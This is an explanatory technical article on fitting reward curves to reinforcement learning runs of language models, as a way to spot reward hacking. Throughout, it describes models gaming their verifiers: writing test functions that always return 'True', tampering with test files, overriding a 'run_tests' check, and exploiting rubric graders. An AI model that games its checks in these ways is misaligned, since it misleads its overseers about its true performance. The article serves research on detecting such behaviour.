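# Using fitted reward curves to spot anomalous reinforcement learning runs

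## Reward curves, reward hacking and the idea of a baseline

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score called a reward for each attempt, and is adjusted to score higher. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the models' skill at step-by-step reasoning and acting as agents comes from it. Teams monitor a training run by plotting average reward against training steps or computing time. The curve usually rises quickly, then slows and levels off. Since 2025, researchers have fitted mathematical curves to the early part of a run to forecast where the reward will end up.

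Such a forecast might also help detect reward hacking. Models sometimes raise their reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. If reward follows a predictable curve when a model learns the task as intended, then a run that departs from its curve may be suspect.

### One step of training

A training step begins with a batch of prompts, such as math problems. The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, gives each rollout a reward, often 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the higher-reward ones more likely.

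Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from DeepSeek, compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts 4 of 16 answers, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest. If all 16 answers receive the same grade, their weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Standard GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

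*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model over 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, making 512 graded answers. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A rule-based verifier compared final answers to maths problems with the known solutions and ran code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models (networks trained to predict a quality score) for these reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large training runs.

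### What the graph measures

Measured reward is the reward the verifier issues, whether or not the answer deserves it. True performance is how often the model does the intended task, as judged by a grader that the exploit does not fool. Much of the literature calls measured reward "proxy reward" and true performance "true" or "gold" reward. The pass rate is the share of sampled answers that the verifier accepts, so it equals the average measured reward when rewards are only 0 or 1.

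*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the main work on forecasting these curves, measures the pass rate every 100 training steps on 1,000 prompts held out of training, with 16 answers to each. It plots the pass rate against reinforcement learning compute in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), though other researchers use training steps. Testing on held-out prompts guards against memorised answers, but not against a model that has learned to fool the verifier, because the same verifier grades the held-out prompts.

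A recipe is the full set of training choices, including the model, data, loss function, batch size and answer length. Even small choices can matter a good deal. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, the pass rate their fitted curve approached rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecast therefore holds for only one recipe, and changing the recipe mid-run can bend the curve even without reward hacking.

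### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high measured reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might receive a problem along with the file of tests that will check its solution. Instead of solving the problem, the model writes its own test function that always returns "True". The verifier runs the tests, they pass, and the model receives full reward. Training then makes the trick more likely, just as it would make a good solution more likely.

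*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a small environment around this exploit. The task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that holds the test. A separate check, which is never used in training, measures true performance against the original numbers. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to hack under reinforcement learning, while the other six got better at the arithmetic, so a flawed verifier evidently does not always lead to hacking.

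The results changed when the researchers trained the models, before reinforcement learning, on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six models that had not hacked before, ended up hacking in 96.3% of its answers, always by tampering with the test file. Measured reward rose while true performance collapsed. In some models, true performance levelled off before hacking became dominant, while others had been producing correct solutions and switched to hacking.

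Rewriting tests is a blatant case of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places it at the far end of a range that starts with padding answers to please a grader and passes through guessing a right answer and inventing the reasoning behind it. The survey attributes the whole range to the way a reward compresses a rich goal into a single score, so that quite different behaviours earn the same score.

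### Why the reward curve is not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out what follows from this for training with automatic verifiers. Assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The pass rate *p* is then a sum,

*p* = *p*<sub>G</sub> + *p*<sub>H</sub>,

where *p*<sub>G</sub> is the probability of a correct answer and *p*<sub>H</sub> the probability of a hack. Training pushes up the sum and is indifferent to the split. Let *q* be the share of hacks among accepted answers, so that true performance is *p*(1 − *q*). If the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 10% to 40%, true performance falls from 54% to 48%, and the graph shows a healthy run.

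The gap between pass rate and correctness was far larger in their language-model experiment. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the pass rate rose while correctness fell. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

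Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, no analysis of the training log alone can detect reward hacking, even if the log contains every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient. The verifier would have issued the same rewards whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were hacks, so training would have taken the same course and left the same log. Any alarm that depends only on the log must therefore go off as often in the clean case as in the hacked one.

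In the proof, outside knowledge includes any information about correctness that the verifier did not supply. An engineer uses such knowledge even when they open an accepted answer, find a test function that always returns "True" and call it a cheat. The researchers' remedy also relies on outside knowledge, because they checked a sample of accepted answers for correctness and used the results to correct the training. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers, correctness reached 95.2%.

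A fitted baseline also brings in outside knowledge, though of a weaker sort. It depends on an assumption about how fast reward rises, and where it levels off, when a model learns without hacking. If that assumption holds, a departure from the curve gives some information about whether the model is hacking. Otherwise, the proof applies in full, because steep climbs from real skill and from an exploit can look identical on a graph.

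### From planning tool to alarm

Khatri and colleagues fitted reward curves to compare training recipes at lower cost, not to detect anomalous runs. Large reinforcement learning runs are expensive, and a recipe that looks best early on may lose to another with more compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of each run so that they could predict results at larger budgets without paying for every run in full. In their largest test, they fitted the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and forecast the next 50,000, and the later measurements followed the forecast closely. *How to scale RL* (2025), from the newsletter Interconnects, also describes the method as a way to compare design choices and decide which algorithm to run for longer.

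Detecting reward hacking with a fitted curve requires a more accurate fit than planning does, since planning only requires a rough forecast of where a run will end up. For detection, hacking must bend the reward curve by more than the forecast's error. An exploit that spreads slowly from the start of a run might not cause a visible bend, because it could become part of the fitted curve. Innocent causes of a bend must also be rare or easy to rule out.

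The core experiments of Khatri and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers. Khalifa and colleagues point out that in this setting, matching the answer is nearly the same as solving the problem, so there is little to exploit. These runs are therefore decent evidence for the shape of reward curves when models are learning mostly without reward hacking, but they provide almost no evidence about how hacking changes that shape.

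### Earlier work

Two papers from 2022 anticipated parts of the idea. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. As the agents grew more capable, true performance dropped in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. In one traffic simulation, the intended goal was short journeys, but the agents were rewarded for high average speed. Small models learned to merge cars onto the motorway smoothly, while larger ones kept the motorway traffic fast by stopping the merging cars on the ramp altogether.

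Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case of hacking, which is a fair warning about forecasts made before a jump. But they also found that measured reward rose sharply at these thresholds, and a curve-based alarm would be designed to detect a sudden rise above the forecast. The jumps they found, however, appeared mainly in comparisons between models of different sizes, while a monitor has to detect a jump within a single run.

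They also proposed treating the problem as anomaly detection and introduced a benchmark called Polynomaly. Their detectors compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent and did not use reward curves. Results were uneven. One detector rated a bad agent as more anomalous than a good one 88.9% of the time on one traffic task but 45.2% of the time on the epidemic task, where random guessing would give 50%.

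Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, supplied the curve-fitting. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement as the "gold" standard, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the imitations. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started, and α and β are fitted constants. The score rises, peaks at log *d* = α/β − 1, and then falls as the model exploits the imitation's mistakes.

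Gao and colleagues also tried to model the measured score but could not get a satisfactory fit. When they extrapolated their formulas, the actual measured score was systematically higher than predicted. This is a problem for an alarm, because such a gap could be caused by reward hacking or equally by a poorly chosen formula, and it would be hard to tell which from measured reward alone.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the gold-score curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the law. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. These laws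 need a trusted grader to supply the gold score, and a team that can use one throughout training has less need for fitted curves to detect anomalous runs.

Before training starts, *SimHack* (2026) forecasts when detectable hacking will begin, to compare different orderings of the training prompts. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.79 with onset in real training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a chart-reading model that was rewarded only for the format of its answers. The model's reward grew 4.7-fold, while its accuracy grew 1.1-fold.

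*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to the present question. It derives a saturating curve for GRPO training from the optimiser's settings, and this curve accounted for at least 91% of the variance in training reward across three models. However, the paper argues that a reward curve alone cannot distinguish reward hacking from several other failures, including unstable training and groups of answers too similar to teach the model anything. To identify hacking, it looks for a gap between the training curve and an evaluation curve. It also finds that the simple exponential used in earlier studies cannot reproduce the slow start of many runs, so a run could depart from that baseline in its first steps only because of the choice of formula.

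## Choosing the curve

Many curves fit the early points of a run closely but diverge later, so the choice of formula determines what a normal run should look like. Researchers have used five main formulas: a sigmoid, a power law, a straight line in the logarithm of compute, a single exponential, and an S-shaped curve from the physics of damped springs.

### The sigmoid

Khatri and colleagues use the formula

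*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>).

*R*(*C*) is the pass rate after *C* GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the midpoint, is the compute at which the run has made half its gain. *B* is the steepness, and its meaning is clearer after some rearranging:

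(*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*A* − *R*) = (*C*/*C*<sub>mid</sub>)<sup>*B*</sup>.

The left side is the gain already made divided by the gain still to come. Each doubling of compute multiplies that ratio by 2<sup>*B*</sup>.

For their standard recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues fitted *A* = 0.61, *B* = 1.92 and *C*<sub>mid</sub> = 2,542 GPU-hours. With these values, doubling the compute multiplies the ratio of gain achieved to gain remaining by about 3.8. The curve reaches about 70% of the total gain at 4,000 GPU-hours, 90% at 8,000 and 97% at 16,000. If the run had started at a pass rate of 0.35, the total gain would be 0.26, and going from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours would add less than 0.02.

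The three numbers vary a lot between recipes. In the table below, the last column is calculated from the formula, and the other columns are the published fits.

| Recipe | *A* | *B* | *C*<sub>mid</sub> (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 768 answers per batch | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| 2,048 answers per batch | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 39,700 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
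| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 16,100 |
| Maths and code together, maths score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 | 8,500 |
| Maths and code together, code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 12,600 |

At 8,000 GPU-hours the standard recipe has made 90% of its gain, while the recipe with the larger batch has made only 37%. Anyone who judged the second run by the first run's curve would think it was failing. The last two rows come from a single run, so even one run can need a separate baseline for each kind of task.

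### The power law

Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law instead. Applied to the pass rate it would be

*R*(*C*) = *A* − *D*/*C*<sup>*B*</sup>,

for compute above some threshold. *A* is again the ceiling, *D* is a constant that sets the size of the remaining gap, and *B* says how fast the gap closes, since doubling the compute divides the gap by 2<sup>*B*</sup>.

The sigmoid turns into this curve at high compute. When *C* is much larger than *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the term *x* = (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup> is small, and 1/(1 + *x*) is close to 1 − *x*. Putting that into the sigmoid gives

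*R*(*C*) ≈ *A* − (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) *C*<sub>mid</sub><sup>*B*</sup> / *C*<sup>*B*</sup>,

which is the power law with *D* = (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) *C*<sub>mid</sub><sup>*B*</sup>. For the standard recipe the two curves nearly agree at 8,000 GPU-hours, with 89% of the gain against 90%. At the midpoint, however, the power law puts the gain at zero, and below that it heads towards minus infinity.

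Khatri and colleagues compared the power law and the sigmoid on their 100,000 GPU-hour run. Fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every held-out problem. Starting the window at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 for both windows, and the run did level off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late points, such as those between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, which makes it of little use for forecasting.

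The fit fails because it includes points from before the midpoint, which was at about 10,900 GPU-hours for this run. Those points sit well above the power law that describes the end of the run, so the fit can only reach them by flattening the curve. A flatter curve has further to rise, which makes the fitted ceiling higher.

This is a single run, though, and according to the fitted sigmoid it had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, so the window included most of the bend. The comparison is good evidence against using a power law for early forecasts, but weaker evidence that a sigmoid can predict the ceiling of a run whose curve has barely begun to bend.

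### The log-linear law

Some runs stop before they bend at all. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, faced this problem with small language models that they trained first on human chess games and then, by reinforcement learning, on chess puzzles. Most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve, where the data cannot pin down a ceiling. They therefore used a straight line:

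*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>ref</sub> + *B*<sub>lin</sub> log<sub>10</sub>(*C*/*C*<sub>ref</sub>).

*R*<sub>ref</sub> is the pass rate at a chosen reference compute *C*<sub>ref</sub>, and the slope *B*<sub>lin</sub> is the amount that each tenfold increase in compute adds to the pass rate. Researchers found that this slope grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so a healthy slope for one starting model may be too steep or too shallow for another.

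The line is a first-order Taylor expansion of the sigmoid, which makes it a tangent on a logarithmic axis. It stays close to the sigmoid only over a short range. For the standard recipe above, the tangent at the midpoint is too high by about 4 percentage points of the gain at twice the midpoint, and it has passed the ceiling by four times the midpoint.

### The exponential and the three-phase curve

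Studies of smaller GRPO runs often plot reward against training steps and fit a single exponential,

*R*(*t*) = *R*<sub>∞</sub> − (*R*<sub>∞</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>) e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>.

Here *t* counts steps, *R*<sub>∞</sub> is the plateau (the counterpart of *A*), and λ is the rate at which the remaining gap closes. Reward rises fastest at the first step. One earlier version set the timescale 1/λ to the model's size raised to the power 0.3, so a model ten times larger takes about twice as long.

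Since many runs start slowly, Ghosh and colleagues prefer a curve with three phases:

*R*(*t*) = *R*<sub>∞</sub> − (*R*<sub>∞</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>)(1 + ω*t*) e<sup>−ω*t*</sup>.

The single rate ω sets the timing of the whole curve. The curve starts flat, is steepest at *t* = 1/ω, when it has made about 26% of its total gain, and then levels off.

The three phases come from earlier work by an overlapping team. Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four compressed Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Reward crept up over the first tenth of training, rose steeply over the second tenth and was nearly flat after that. They fitted

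*R*(*t*) = α*r*<sub>init</sub> + β*s* + γ / (1 + e<sup>−δ(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>),

where *t* is now the fraction of the run completed, *r*<sub>init</sub> the initial reward and *s* the model's size in billions of parameters. The fitted constants were α = 1.009, β = 2.500, γ = 0.401, δ = 39.875 and *t*<sub>0</sub> = 0.1. With those values, the S-shaped term goes from 10% to 90% of its height between about 4% and 16% of the run.

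This formula would make a poor baseline. It measures time as the fraction of the run completed, so the same early points fall at different places on the curve depending on how long the team plans to train. The constants are also hard to interpret. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the term β*s* adds 20 to the reward at step zero, whereas the S-shaped term never adds more than 0.4.

Nimmaturi and colleagues also describe the same curves with a power law, in which the remaining gap shrinks as the step number raised to the power −0.3, and their abstract calls the pattern exponential saturation. These are three different descriptions of the end of a run. Under the power law, the step number has to grow about tenfold to halve the gap, so reward keeps rising slowly long after the S-shaped term has flattened. They report that both formulas fit the data closely, especially on the plateau. The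 power law also requires the run's highest reward as an input, which isn't known until the run ends.

### How far apart the curves are

The next table compares the five main curves as percentages of the total gain. The first three columns use the standard recipe's values from Khatri and colleagues, with the log-linear law as the tangent at the midpoint. The last two use rates chosen so that the curves reach half their gain at the same point, assuming every step uses the same amount of compute.

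| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Power law | Log-linear | Exponential | Three-phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | −500 | 5 | 24 | 14 |
| 2,542 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 70 | 58 | 72 | 66 | 74 |
| 8,000 | 90 | 89 | 105 | 89 | 97 |
| 16,000 | 97 | 97 | 138 | 99 | 100 |

The sigmoid and the three-phase curve are almost identical up to the midpoint, but at 8,000 GPU-hours they differ by 7 points. If a clean run followed the sigmoid, the difference in formula alone would make it depart from the three-phase curve. Compared with this three-phase curve, the run would appear to flatten early. If a team instead fitted the three-phase curve to the first part of the run, the fit would tend to put the ceiling too low, and the run would later climb above it.

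### Why reward levels off

A pass rate has to level off because it cannot exceed 1, but this limit doesn't explain why it would level off at 0.61 or follow a particular curve to get there.

This is partly because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt whose answers all earn the same reward, and such prompts become more common as the model learns to solve more prompts on every attempt. Ghosh and colleagues saw the share of such prompts grow during training, most visibly in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model. A penalty for drifting from the reference model, if the recipe includes one, also works against further gains.

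Two papers from 2026 go further and derive the shape of the curve, each from a quite different mechanism.

### Training as a choice among strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, start from the idea that training mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on maths, sampling 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three methods across its answers, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the original model's 16. Training may therefore have done more than reweight existing strategies, although 16 samples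 could easily miss a strategy that the original model had but rarely used.

Their mathematical model splits each answer into two stages. The model first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. Let *u* be the probability of picking a strategy that works on the training prompt. With a vanishingly small drift penalty, *u* grows according to

d*u*/d*C* = *k* [*u*(1 − *u*)]<sup>2</sup>,

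where *C* is training time, standing in for compute, and *k* is a constant. Growth is slow when *u* is near 0, because the model rarely samples anything that works. It is slow again near 1, because nearly everything works and there is little contrast left to learn from. The equation has the solution

*kC* = *H*(*u*) − *H*(*p*), with *H*(*u*) = (2*u* − 1)/(*u*(1 − *u*)) + 2 ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)),

where *p* is the value of *u* at the start.

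This solution approximates both a sigmoid and a straight line over a limited range. As *u* goes from *a* to *b*, ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) is nearly linear in log *C*, and it would be exactly linear if the curve were a sigmoid. Over the same range, *u* itself is nearly linear in log *C*, which gives the log-linear law. The errors in both approximations shrink with the square of *b* − *a*. On a set of test problems, the derivation's ceiling *A* is the average success rate of a model that always picks the strategies favoured by training but carries them out no better than before. *A* can therefore be well below 1.

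The scaling result relies on strong assumptions. It covers a single training prompt and infinitely small training steps. It assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed, and that its skill at carrying out a strategy stops changing once the period under study begins. At that point, all working strategies must be equally likely, and so must all failing ones. Training on the one prompt must also help on every test problem. Real runs use thousands of prompts and change the whole network.

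The size of the error is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues state that their error bounds stay below 1% for stretches of up to 30 percentage points of *u*. But their appendix gives bounds of 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the log-linear law for the stretch from 65% to 95%, when the test problem most closely resembles the training prompt.

Starting from *p* = 0.1, the value behind those bounds, the equation gives a local steepness *B* of about 3.3 when *u* is at 50%, 2.4 at 90% and 1.2 at 99%. A sigmoid keeps *B* constant, so one that runs through the points where *u* is 50% and 70% forecasts almost 98% when *u* has really reached 95%. A clean run would therefore end up slightly below its forecast and look to a monitor as if it had flattened early. This shortfall is systematic, so averaging over more measurements would not remove it.

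### Training as a damped spring

Ghosh and colleagues begin with the optimiser. Let *e* be the distance between the current average reward and its plateau. They show that, near the plateau, *e* behaves like the position of a weight on a damped spring:

*m* *e*″ + γ *e*′ + κ *e* = noise.

The primes stand for rates of change, *m* is an effective mass, γ (now a different quantity from the one above) is the damping and κ is the stiffness that pulls reward towards the plateau. The mass and damping depend on three training settings:

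*m* = [(1 + μ) + κητ<sup>2</sup>] / 2η and γ = [(1 − μ) − κητ] / η.

The learning rate is η, and the momentum μ is the fraction of the previous update that the optimiser carries into the next one. The lag τ is the number of steps by which the copy of the model that generates the answers is behind the copy being trained. Momentum and lag both add mass to the system, and lag also removes damping. The number of answers per prompt affects only the noise.

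The shape of the reward curve depends on the damping ratio ζ = γ / (2√(κ*m*)). When ζ is well above 1, reward approaches the plateau along the single exponential, with λ = κ/γ. When ζ equals 1, reward follows the three-phase curve, with ω = √(κ/*m*). When ζ is below 1, reward overshoots the plateau and oscillates around it. If κητ exceeds 1 − μ, the damping becomes negative and the equation predicts oscillations that grow over time.

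This model assumes that the average reward alone summarises the state of the entire network. It also assumes small steps, a short lag and a run already near its plateau. The researchers measure the stiffness from the early slope of the curve and use it as an input to the model.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the oscillating regime only in a toy problem with one prompt and eight possible answers, each with a fixed reward. The single-number assumption holds exactly in this problem. They set the learning rate to 0.3 and momentum to 0.8, measured a stiffness of 0.12, and then made the answer-writing copy increasingly stale. The formula puts the threshold at a lag of about 5.6 steps. As the lag grew, reward first approached the plateau smoothly, then overshot it once, and then swung around it repeatedly. The swings stayed bounded because reward cannot exceed that of the best answer. They leave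 testing on a language model to future work, so for now oscillation is only a possible innocent cause of a rise above the forecast.

Their language-model runs don't quite match the theory. They place all of these runs deep in the heavily damped regime because the learning rate was small. In that regime, the slow start should last only about (1 + μ)/(2(1 − μ)) steps, or roughly ten at the common momentum setting of μ = 0.9, and a single exponential should describe the rest. Yet they fit the three-phase curve, in which the slow start and the later climb share a timescale, and attribute the good fit to momentum and lag. The slow start may have another cause. In the strategy model, reward also rises slowly at first, because the language model seldom succeeds.

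Not all runs start slowly. Khatri and colleagues saw reward rise fast and almost linearly during roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and they usually leave that stretch out of their fits.

### Which curve to use as a baseline

For a held-out pass rate plotted against compute, the sigmoid is the best default. It has a ceiling, which any test for reward above the ceiling requires, and fits to different windows of the largest published run gave the same ceiling. But the sigmoid needs a run that has visibly begun to bend. Before that, the log-linear law is the better choice because it has one parameter fewer and doesn't estimate where the run will level off. Every healthy run eventually drops below a straight line, however, so a shortfall against the log-linear law is weak evidence of a problem. The power law is useful mainly as a check late in a run, when it should agree with the sigmoid. The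 three-phase curve suits reward logged at every step of a small GRPO run, especially one with a slow start, though it may plateau too soon.

Goodness of fit does little to decide between the sigmoid and the log-linear law. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to ten sets of benchmark scores from two training runs and compared their *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for. The two values never differed by more than 0.04, and the log-linear law fit better on three of the ten sets. A clear difference appeared only when they continued the runs past the fitted range.

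A close fit does not guarantee meaningful parameters either. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the sigmoid fitted to the maths-trained model had a ceiling of 1.0 and a midpoint of about 20,000 steps, although the fit covered only 200 steps. For the model trained on both maths and code, fitting the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in steps. The ceilings differed because answers grew longer during training, so later steps took more GPU-hours.

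A close fit also doesn't show why reward rose. The strategy model and the spring model both produce a slow start, a climb and a plateau, but this shape comes from the supply of successful answers in the first and from momentum and lag in the second. Any process that starts slowly and approaches a limit will produce a similar curve. The equation for *u* requires only that some strategies earn reward and others do not, so it would describe the spread of an exploit as well as that of a legitimate strategy.

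## Fitting the curve to a run

A training run produces several reward curves, so a team must first choose which one to fit. It can use the training reward, the pass rate on held-out prompts, or the score a second grader gives to the same answers.

### Training reward or held-out pass rate

Training reward needs no extra measurement because the run produces a value at every step, and having that many points makes the fit steady. Held-out measurements are sparser, and Ghosh and colleagues logged them only every 100 steps. With 4 answers per prompt, most of their held-out fits reached an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.55 to 0.69, well below their fits to training reward. With 16 answers per prompt, the held-out fits improved to between 0.92 and 0.98. The researchers attribute the poor fits to sparse logging rather than to the formula.

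Training reward is an average over a changing set of prompts. Each step draws different ones, and the model sees the same prompts again in later epochs (passes through the data), so it can memorise answers. The recipe may also change the mix on purpose. For example, Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a prompt once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. The remaining prompts are harder, which lowers the average training reward even as the model improves.

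Some rewards also depend on more than correctness. The coding environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, so average reward would rise if the model learned only to write valid Python.

The pass rate on a fixed set of held-out prompts avoids these problems and is usually the best series to fit, even though the training verifier grades the responses to those prompts too.

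### What held-out prompts cannot catch

An exploit that works on any prompt raises the held-out score along with the training reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against a list of weighted criteria. A panel of three stronger models then regraded answers to 300 held-out prompts in each field.

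GPT-4o-mini's scores on these unseen questions rose until the end of training or close to it, while the panel's scores levelled off much earlier. The researchers also looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited at each checkpoint. In the medical run, the share of these that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%.

True performance can fall even when the held-out score is high. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model trained for 150 steps against a degraded verifier had a final score of 0.940 from that verifier on 96 held-out problems. Its true performance on the same problems, measured by an exact grader, fell from 0.731 before training to 0.667. The same starting model reached 0.871 on average when trained against the exact grader.

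Held-out prompts are more useful against flaws that affect single tasks, because such flaws can open a gap between the training and held-out curves. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies unit tests that always accept a particular wrong program for a particular problem. A model that learns to submit that program gains nothing on other problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, lists an experiment in which leaky unit tests raised training reward by 8.37 points and left held-out accuracy almost unchanged.

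Training tends to favour the exploits that held-out prompts fail to reveal. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains why. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, training makes that answer more likely on other prompts as well. Each prompt on which the verifier rejects it makes it less likely. Training therefore tends to eliminate wrong answers that the verifier accepts on only a few prompts and reinforce those it accepts on many, which it will usually accept on the held-out prompts too.

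### Using a second grader

A second grader, such as a panel of stronger models or a stricter set of tests, can expose such an exploit unless the exploit fools it too. Wong and colleagues instead measured performance with the loophole closed. During training, their model could define its own function called "run_tests", which replaced the real tests. For evaluation, they drew the function's name from eleven alternatives, so a model that had only learned to write "run_tests" gained nothing from it. This method is precise and takes few resources, but it requires knowing the loophole in advance.

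Model panels require less advance knowledge but cost far more. Mahmoud and colleagues needed three calls to leading models for every criterion on every prompt at every checkpoint. Few teams could afford that many calls for 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each.

A sensible compromise is to fit the held-out pass rate from the training verifier and have the second grader score a small sample of the same answers at a few checkpoints. Successful hacking raises the verifier's pass rate, so an overshoot would appear there, while the second grader's score would stall or fall. The second grader is mainly useful here for checking the part of the run used as the baseline.

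### The fitting procedure

Khatri and colleagues fit their curves as follows:

1. Set aside 1,000 prompts, chosen at random from the training data.
2. Every 100 training steps, sample 16 answers to each prompt and record the pass rate and the GPU-hours used so far.
3. Discard the points from roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours.
4. Take every ceiling *A* from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and pair it with each of 100 evenly spaced midpoints *C*<sub>mid</sub> from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours. For each pair, find the steepness *B* that fits the points best.
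5. Keep the combination with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

The measurements are steady because each checkpoint is tested on 16,000 answers, which keeps the standard error of the pass rate to about 0.004 at most. The prompts stay the same, so changes in prompt difficulty cannot distort the curve. A training batch in the same experiments had only 48 prompts. If the pass rates of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.35, the choice of prompts alone typically moves a batch's average by about 0.05.

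*EdgeBench* (2026) shows the benefit of averaging in a related setting, where AI agents learn from their surroundings over 12 hours without reinforcement learning. A sigmoid fitted the agents' progress more closely as the researchers averaged it over more tasks.

Measuring every 100 steps works well for long runs. Khatri and colleagues' largest run lasted 7,400 steps, which gives about 74 points, roughly 36 of them between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. Wong and colleagues' coding runs lasted 400 steps, so the same interval would give four points to fit a curve with three unknowns. A team with short runs should measure every five or ten steps, using fewer answers each time if necessary.

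The early cut-off removes the fast initial rise and also temporary instabilities that can look like a plateau. Khatri and colleagues chose 1,500 GPU-hours by trial, because a later cut-off left too few points and an earlier one let in noise. That cut-off was about the length of the first epoch for most of their smaller runs, so other teams should probably set theirs in epochs instead of copying the number. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which fits the same curve to a different kind of training, drops the data from the first 100,000 generated answers for similar reasons.

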